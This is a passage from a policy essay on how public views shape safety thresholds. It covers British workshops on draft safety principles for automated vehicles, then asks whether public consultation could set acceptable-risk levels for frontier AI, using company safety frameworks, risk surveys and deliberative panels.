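| Clear explanations of how the system handles risk | 6 |
| Experience from public trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

Participants also wanted regulators to keep checking vehicles after approval. One driver in Leicester feared that companies would put all their effort into impressing people at first and let standards slip later. Participants asked for continuing data on incidents, malfunctions and errors, and rural non-drivers wanted a fault in one vehicle to trigger a review of the whole system. Many wanted all the data to be public, even though some admitted they might not read it. Participants expected to need less evidence once the technology became familiar, as has happened with aircraft.

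### From the workshops to the draft principles

The draft statement has ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk
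8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they operate

Many of the participants' concerns appear in this list, while others did not influence it or fall under different rules.

| What participants said | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Describe the standard through behaviour | Most of the principles describe behaviour |
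| Allow for local roads and weather | Principles 4, 9 and 10 cover this |
| Give way to emergency vehicles | Principle 8 covers interaction with the emergency services |
| Set concrete, measurable criteria | The draft gives examples of behaviour but no pass marks |
| Require more than "careful and competent" (some participants) | The draft sets the standard at "equivalent" |
| Show common sense and intuition | The draft asks for "contextually appropriate" responses to hazards but mentions neither quality |
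| Explain to passengers what the vehicle is doing | The government thinks other rules should deal with explainability |
| Have independent bodies certify vehicles | A government agency will authorise them under separate rules |
| Publish data on performance | The transport secretary will report every year, but the government has not settled the measures |

The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* names the agency as the Vehicle Certification Agency, one of the bodies participants said they would trust. The document describes the call for evidence as the most recent step, so that decision did not come from the workshops.

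The workshops were also probably not the only source of the principles that match their findings. Respondents to the call for evidence had described careful and competent driving in much the same terms, and the government drew its five main themes from both sources: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. The workshops seem to have done more to confirm that a list of behaviours made sense to ordinary people than to change the list.

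The protection for particular groups of road users came from the call for evidence, where 85% of those who answered the question supported a principle on equality and fairness. The consultation says no group should be made less safe in order to improve safety overall. However, principle 6 warns only against a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group, which could permit a small increase for cyclists, for example, if everyone else became much safer.

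### Behaviours instead of a numerical limit

The draft sets no crash rate, death rate or percentage improvement over human drivers. One respondent to the call for evidence and one workshop participant had suggested a figure, such as a set percentage fewer collisions or a level matching the safest drivers. The *Automated vehicles* consultation gives several reasons for rejecting this idea:

- British trials will be too small to show reliably whether vehicles meet a numerical standard in the short to medium term.
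- Risk differs between types of road, and police records miss some collisions.
- A badly chosen figure could keep out vehicles that would save lives.
- Crash statistics arrive only after vehicles are in use, too late for the decision to authorise them.

The lack of data is a serious problem when estimating death rates. A fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without killing anyone before a regulator could be 95% confident that its death rate was below one per 91 million miles, the American figure used in the previous section. No British trial will approach that distance soon.

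Behaviour is easier to examine in advance. Testers can use simulations, private tracks and public roads to see whether a vehicle anticipates a child stepping into the road or leaves enough space for a cyclist. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The same descriptions of behaviour could later help officials judge whether a vehicle in a crash had been driving acceptably.

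The consultation assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This may not hold, because automated vehicles can fail in ways that human drivers don't. Respondents to the call for evidence pointed out that a system might be consistently wrong in certain situations. A vehicle could pass every test and still have a rare fault, and thousands of vehicles with the same software would share it.

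Once vehicles are in use, the transport secretary must assess the Act's two safety outcomes every year, which will require some comparison with human drivers' crash rates. The government's objections to a numerical standard are much weaker at that stage. Less serious harms also produce usable data sooner. The consultation cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. A regulator could therefore authorise vehicles based on their behaviour and later use a numerical limit on crashes to decide when to investigate or suspend them. The draft does not propose such a limit or rule one out.

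### How industry and safety groups responded

The government's summary of the call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles*, covers responses from 11 safety and road user groups, 7 vehicle or technology companies, 7 trade bodies and 9 insurance organisations, among others. No disability group responded. The summary often attributes views to industry but rarely to safety groups, so the two are difficult to compare precisely.

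Some respondents thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard. They argued that it would imply accepting the current number of deaths, and that the public would expect more from a machine. Several workshop participants made similar arguments, and one compared automated vehicles to surgeons, from whom people expect more than ordinary human performance. Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or knew how to measure it.

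Companies also wanted Britain to match a draft regulation from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops international vehicle rules. The draft requires automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The government largely accepted industry's case and set the standard at "equivalent", because a higher one might add to the international requirements and delay both the vehicles and their safety benefits. It did so even though DG Cities' DeepSafe surveys, which the consultation cites, found greater support for safer vehicles.

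Industry and the public differed more over evidence. Several companies wanted regulators to rely on the safety case that the UNECE regulation requires, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe. Some of them thought comparisons with human drivers were unhelpful and unnecessary. Workshop participants distrusted information from manufacturers, and the rural drivers thought it essential to compare the system with a careful and competent human. These positions are partly compatible, since an independent body could examine a company's safety case and publish its conclusions.

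Most respondents who discussed incident reporting wanted companies to report near misses, because they can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. Some industry respondents said this data was neither useful nor practical for judging automated driving, and another respondent noted that comparable figures for human drivers don't usually exist. Without those figures, near misses are a poor basis for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers, but regulators could still use them to see whether a fleet is becoming safer. The government has not decided which measures to use.

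The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a safety charity, suggested in its response that the principles could also help to communicate with the public. The workshop findings support this idea, but suggest that the principles would first need clearer explanations and examples.

### What the public could still influence

In *Start of new DfT research into public perceptions of automated vehicles*, DG Cities presented the workshops as a way to ensure that public views "shape emerging legislation". By then, Parliament had chosen careful and competent drivers as the minimum standard. Participants could call this benchmark unreasonable, as nine did in the final survey, but they could not replace it with another, such as a fixed number of deaths per billion miles. Their main influence was on how to interpret and explain the standard.

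The Act left an important choice open, because the statement may require a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers. The workshops provide only limited evidence on this choice. Some participants wanted a higher standard, and most accepted the benchmark when they understood it to mean well above average. The workshops can't show how many people would prefer a higher standard if it delayed the vehicles, and delay was the government's main reason for not proposing one.

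As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published a response to the consultation or a final statement. Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that it would be asked to approve the statement in 2027. The government expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half of that year. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

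There is still time to gather better evidence, and the workshop report recommends testing the statement's language on a representative British sample. Researchers could tell half the respondents that "careful and competent" means the very best drivers, and the other half that it means sober, attentive drivers who follow the rules. If support were much lower in the second group, the approval recorded in the workshops would not apply to the standard in the draft. Researchers could also ask whether people would wait two more years for vehicles that were twice as safe.

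## Whether public answers can set safety thresholds for AI

In Britain, Parliament chose the safety standard for automated vehicles, and the government then asked people what that standard should mean. Companies that build the most capable AI models mostly set their own safety thresholds, and almost none has committed to asking the public which risks are acceptable.

### Who sets the thresholds now

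At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. They based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each one from 0%, if the framework did not mention it, to 100%. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores.

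One criterion calls for a structured process for seeking the public's views on risk tolerance, and for conditions under which regulators must have a say in what risk is acceptable. Eleven companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it uses outside research and information from industry forums to set its thresholds, which is not the same as asking the public.

Under the weights that Stelling and colleagues used, going from 0% to 100% on this criterion would raise a company's overall grade by less than one percentage point. The overall grades ranged from 8% to 34%. The scores also reflect only what companies commit to in their frameworks, and a company could consult the public without promising to, as Meta did in its forums with Stanford.

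Two other assessments, both by the Future of Life Institute, had similar results. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gave all five companies it covered 0% on the same criterion. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares how nine companies set their risk tolerance, and its comparison includes no public consultation. Four of the nine have not published their own framework. OpenAI's framework draws on the company's own research and, where appropriate, on advice from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government.

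The companies' definitions of serious harm vary widely. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for catastrophic misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither definition includes the probability of harm the company would accept, so a company that would accept a 10% risk of such a disaster could use the same definition as one that would accept only 0.1%.

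The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets companies choose their own thresholds. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, justify them, and add safety margins for uncertainty. The summary lists no duty to consult the public.

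Laws in California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Elected legislators have therefore decided how much harm counts as catastrophic, but they have set no numerical limit on its probability. The laws cover any "foreseeable and material" risk of a catastrophe.

### How many people have to agree

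A company or regulator that asked the public would still have to decide how many people must find a risk acceptable. DG Cities' survey of willingness to use automated vehicles, reported by Suraci, shows how much the result depends on that choice.

| Share of people who must be willing | Lowest safety level that is enough, compared with a competent and careful driver |
|---|---|
| One in three | As safe |
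| One in two | Slightly safer |
| Three in four | Much safer |
| Nine in ten | None of the levels in the survey |

The survey can't show which row should set the safety threshold. A company could correctly say that the public accepts vehicles that are slightly safer, while an opponent could correctly say that three in four people would accept only a much safer vehicle. Britain's draft standard of "equivalent" safety would satisfy only the first row, where 36.8% were willing to use a vehicle as safe as a careful and competent driver.

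A regulator may not need a cut-off for passengers, because people who find the vehicle too dangerous can refuse to ride. A taxi company could make money even if only a small minority were willing. The cut-off matters for pedestrians and other bystanders, because they can't refuse. But DG Cities asked people whether they would use the vehicle, not how much risk it should be allowed to impose on others.

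The right cut-off may also depend on how easily a decision can be reversed. A simple majority might be enough for a six-month trial with 50 autonomous vehicles, but a regulator could reasonably want broader agreement before a city redesigns its streets around them. Many countries similarly require more than a simple majority to change their constitution.

### Consent and value judgements

One argument for asking the public is that people should not be exposed to a risk without their consent, but a survey can't provide consent in the strict sense. Even if 70% of a city's residents accept the risk from driverless taxis, they can't consent for the other 30%. A regulator also can't ask every pedestrian for permission.

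Public input can at least show whether most of the people exposed consider the terms fair, and give objectors a chance to change those terms before the taxis arrive. People who are outvoted still need protection, so an upper limit on individual risk, like the one in HSE's framework, should apply whatever the majority says.

A second argument is that thresholds involve value judgements that experts have no special authority to make. Suppose engineers estimate that a fleet will save five passengers a year but kill two more pedestrians. Their expertise helps them estimate those numbers, but not decide whether the exchange is fair.

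Someone will decide how much risk is acceptable even if nobody asks the public. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. Outsiders then struggle to see what that tolerance is, let alone object to it.

One reason for elected legislators to make these judgements is that voters can remove them, but legislators often leave the details to others, as the American state laws do with probability. Evidence of what the public would accept can help whoever decides those details, and voters can compare the decision with it.

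### Unstable answers and the cost of waiting

Critics doubt that public answers are stable enough to use. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended an event at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control rose from about 50% to about 70%. A threshold based on such answers could depend on whether the survey took place before or after the event.

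However, the audience members had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and they were asked how likely a catastrophe is. Regulators should get likelihoods from experts and ask the public what likelihood is acceptable. Views on acceptability may be more stable. In South Korea's deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors, the balance between supporters and opponents hardly changed. Researchers can also ask the same question in several ways, so that regulators can disregard answers that change with the wording.

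Another objection is that people are biased against machines. In DG Cities' survey, only 37% chose road safety as one of their top two priorities for transport, behind affordability and equality between regions. Yet people set a high standard for automated vehicles. Suraci suggests that high safety may seem more attainable for machines, because engineers can program them to follow rules. If so, it is partly reasonable to demand more from a product whose makers can still improve it than from millions of drivers whose habits are hard to change.

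The most serious objection is that high standards can lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this case in their RAND report *The Enemy of Good* (2017), the source of the estimate that Shariff and colleagues cite. They modelled hundreds of possible futures for American roads, comparing introducing automated cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting never saved lives, and in some futures it led to hundreds of thousands more deaths.

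A simplified example shows why. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and automated cars could take over half of all driving. If those cars were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save 2,000 lives a year (40,000 × 0.5 × 0.1). Waiting ten years for better cars would therefore lead to 20,000 more deaths.

Public opinion can also change this calculation. In the same example, cars that are 90% safer would save 18,000 lives a year. If crashes by the early cars caused a backlash that delayed these better cars by a little over 13 months, the delay would cancel out the 20,000 lives saved. Even a regulator who cares only about saving lives therefore has a reason to find out what the public will tolerate.

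The argument also assumes we know that the early cars are 10% safer, but a 10% reduction in deaths is hard to establish. It is also weaker for AI systems that save time or money, because delaying them may not cause any deaths.

### What an average failure rate hides

Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist, objects to thresholds based only on an average. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines robotaxis that never kill their wealthy passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, so roughly 22,500 would die each year. If nobody else died, total road deaths would still fall by more than 40%, from about 40,000. Survey respondents told only about the total wouldn't know that more of the poorer pedestrians would die.

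The same thing can happen with algorithms. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects 2% of benefit claims overall. It might wrongly reject 11% of claims from the tenth of claimants who have foreign documents, and 1% from everyone else. Someone who would accept a 2% error rate for everyone might well object to 11% for people with foreign documents.

Koopman proposes several requirements for autonomous vehicles. A vehicle should cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles, and it should not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. It should also obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason to break them, and avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would. It must meet every requirement, however well it does on the others. Koopman wants the people affected to have a say in how strict each requirement is.

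Koopman's argument challenges choice experiments, which measure how much of one feature people would give up for another. If Koopman is right, researchers should ask about some risks separately instead of working out how many saved passengers compensate for a dead pedestrian. But a long list of strict requirements could keep vehicles that would save many lives off the road. Koopman answers that vehicles should be good enough on each requirement rather than perfect, but this doesn't settle how much overall safety to give up to protect a particular group.

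People also judge individual crashes. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that after each serious crash, people will ask whether they would have avoided it themselves. His main example is a crash involving a robotaxi from the American company Cruise. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then started moving again with her trapped underneath. Koopman thinks people would find the decision to move again the hardest to forgive, because no reasonable driver would have done it.

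The British workshops support his prediction, since participants rarely excused a crash. This way of judging ignores the crashes a company's cars prevent, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to allow a fleet. It is more useful for deciding which crashes to investigate, because a crash that any attentive person would have avoided may reveal a fault in every car that runs the same software.

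### People who did not take part

Even a well-informed panel leaves out nearly everyone its recommendations would affect. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving such a panel the power to decide would require other citizens to defer blindly to people they didn't choose and can't hold to account. Random selection doesn't solve this problem, because deliberation can move members' views away from those of the population they came from.

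Regulators also make rules without consulting most people, as defenders of panels can point out, but a regulator gets its power from a law, and courts and elected politicians can overrule it. A panel can contribute by advising a body that has to answer for the decision. Lafont objects to panels that decide for everyone else, but she sees value in panels that inform or challenge public debate.

Researchers could also test whether a panel's reasoning persuades people who weren't there. Suppose a panel recommends requiring AI agents to get approval for payments above £200. Researchers could show a new national sample the panel's main reasons, along with the best objections, and compare their answers with those of people who saw neither. If the reasons make little difference, the regulator knows it can't rely on the panel's authority to persuade people.

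When companies release an AI model worldwide, even a whole country can be too small a group to survey about its risks. A panel of Americans can't speak for people in Kenya who will face the same risk of an AI-assisted cyberattack and may benefit less from the model.

### When companies sponsor the consultation

Companies have a stake in which risks the public will accept. In June 2023, OpenAI agreed to be the "committed audience" for an exercise in which 1,000 Americans considered how to make AI safe. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), OpenAI promised to attend a discussion with participants and to consider and respond to the report, but it did not promise to follow any of the recommendations.

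Participants repeatedly chose between two statements about AI safety, and could add their own. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but participants wrote all of the top five. The most popular was that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely too heavily on something they don't understand. Participants gave higher priority to oversight and good governance than to any particular risk. Six participants later met OpenAI.

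The success of participants' own statements suggests that the organisers did not simply get back the views they had put in. But the organisers removed statements they could not act on, such as one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This may be sensible in an exercise about how to test AI models. In a study of risk tolerance, it would leave out the views of people who accept no risk, and make everyone else's tolerance look like the public's.

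The Collective Intelligence Project recommended that companies create and empower forums for public input. Yet Stelling and colleagues later gave OpenAI's framework 0% for seeking input from the public or guidance from regulators on risk tolerance. OpenAI had consulted the public once, but its framework gave the public no continuing role in setting thresholds.

A sponsor can also influence the result by choosing the question. For the study that Uber requested, RAND gathered a reasonable range of views by consulting people in industry, government and safety research and running a new survey of the public. But the study was about how to show that automated vehicles are safe enough, not whether a city needs them.

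The researchers' own aims matter too. Suraci discusses how better public knowledge of road casualties could increase support for automated vehicles. Someone who wants to increase that support might be tempted to choose the most encouraging questions. DG Cities did, however, publish a finding that was awkward for the government: most people would not use a vehicle that only matched the government's benchmark. Publishing the full questionnaire lets readers judge whether a sponsor or researcher has slanted it.

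### Catastrophes with no track record

Cars crash often enough for researchers to measure how safe they are, and regulators can suspend a fleet that does badly. Neither is possible for a catastrophe that AI has never caused and that might kill millions of people or more. Some lessons from cars still apply, such as the need to specify the benefits and to ask who bears the risk.

Experts disagree widely about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from less than 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If the public said that it would accept a 1% risk, LeCun's estimate would be less than a hundredth of the limit and Yampolskiy's about 100 times the limit. A threshold would therefore also need a rule for what to do when experts disagree.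 How cautious to be in such cases is partly a value judgement, so it is a good question to put to the public.

Many estimates of extinction risk from AI appear to be far above the risks society accepts elsewhere. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Spread evenly over the remaining 74 years, the AI portion is about 1 in 2,500 a year. The limits set by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) are 1 in 10,000 a year for the risk of death to a member of the public and 1 in 5,000 a year for an industrial accident that kills at least 50 people.

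By this estimate, extinction caused by AI would be about twice as likely as HSE allows for an accident that kills 50 people. Forecasts are much weaker evidence than industrial risk assessments, so the comparison doesn't show that AI breaks the limits. But anyone who accepts the forecast and still wants to continue developing AI needs to explain why it should be held to a much looser standard. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, drug or reactor.

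No published survey appears to have asked people what probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept. Researchers usually ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents estimated the likelihood that AI would lead to human extinction in the next decade or two, using a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of one percentage point. That scale would be too coarse for a question about acceptable risk, because someone who would accept a risk of 1 in a million but not 1 in 1,000 could only answer 0%.

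How likely people think a risk is is also a poor guide to whether they will tolerate it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 American voters. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter thought extinction likely and did not name AI as a top issue. They may be willing to bear the risk, but they may also feel powerless to change it, expect it to come after their lifetime, or not have thought much about their answer.

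Asking people whether they accept AI without stating a probability of harm doesn't show how much risk they accept. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits. They could have been assuming a risk of catastrophe anywhere from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10.

A better survey would describe the benefits of continuing, then ask separate groups about different probabilities. One group could judge a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI model helps someone cause an epidemic that kills a million people, and another group a 1 in 100,000 chance. If both groups gave the same answers, people would probably be reacting to the idea of an epidemic rather than its probability, as in the experiment on drowning birds.

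Researchers should also test whether people care only about the expected number of deaths. A 1 in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people has the same expected toll as the certain death of 8,000. Many people would consider extinction worse because nobody would be left to recover. *The Economics of p(doom)* investigates what probability of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster economic growth. The answer depends on how an economist chooses to value survival and growth, and surveys could show whether the public would weigh them the same way.

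It may be difficult to hold people's attention on existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Messages about existential risk did worst, while those about AI's effects on jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The test measured which messages would get people involved, not which risks they would accept, but it suggests that an open consultation on extinction would mostly attract people who already worry about it. A random sample whose members are paid to attend would be more likely to include people who don't.

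Until such research exists, the public can probably contribute more by judging safeguards than by choosing between risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. For example, people can consider whether a company should release a model when independent experts disagree about its dangers, or how long to delay a cure for further tests.

### Conditions for using public answers

A regulator deciding at what crash rate to suspend a robotaxi fleet, for example, should start by telling participants exactly what it is deciding, by when, and what the law has already settled. If the regulator may suspend the fleet but the city must allow robotaxis, participants should know that before they start deliberating. If a ban is possible, it should be among the answers they can choose.

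An independent body, rather than the robotaxi company or the regulator, should write the questionnaire and choose the experts. The company can help pay for the research, and both the company and its critics can check the material for mistakes and omissions. The independent body should have the right to publish the results even if the sponsor dislikes them.

Before it sees the answers, the regulator should also publish a rule for using them. For example, it could commit to the highest crash rate that two thirds of residents would tolerate when they answer as pedestrians, as long as no group's risk exceeds a fixed ceiling. This prevents anyone from choosing between a simple majority and three quarters after seeing which gives the more convenient result. The rule should also cover what happens if two fair wordings lead to very different crash rates. In that case, the regulator might set the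 rate another way and use the research only to choose safeguards.

A regulator that answers to the public for its decision must be free to depart from the rule. Residents might demand a crash rate so low that the fleet would have to stop, which would send passengers back to more dangerous human-driven cars. The regulator could then allow a higher rate, but it should publish its reasons and estimate how many people the decision would save and whom it would put at greater risk. People who disagree can challenge specific claims more easily than a general assurance that the regulator considered their views.

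Finally, the regulator should set a date for reviewing the threshold and list events that would trigger an earlier review, such as a major software change or a crash that reveals a new kind of fault. AI companies need a similar rule because they often revise their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and gave detailed public reasons. If public answers helped set such a commitment, the company should have to consult the public again before removing it.
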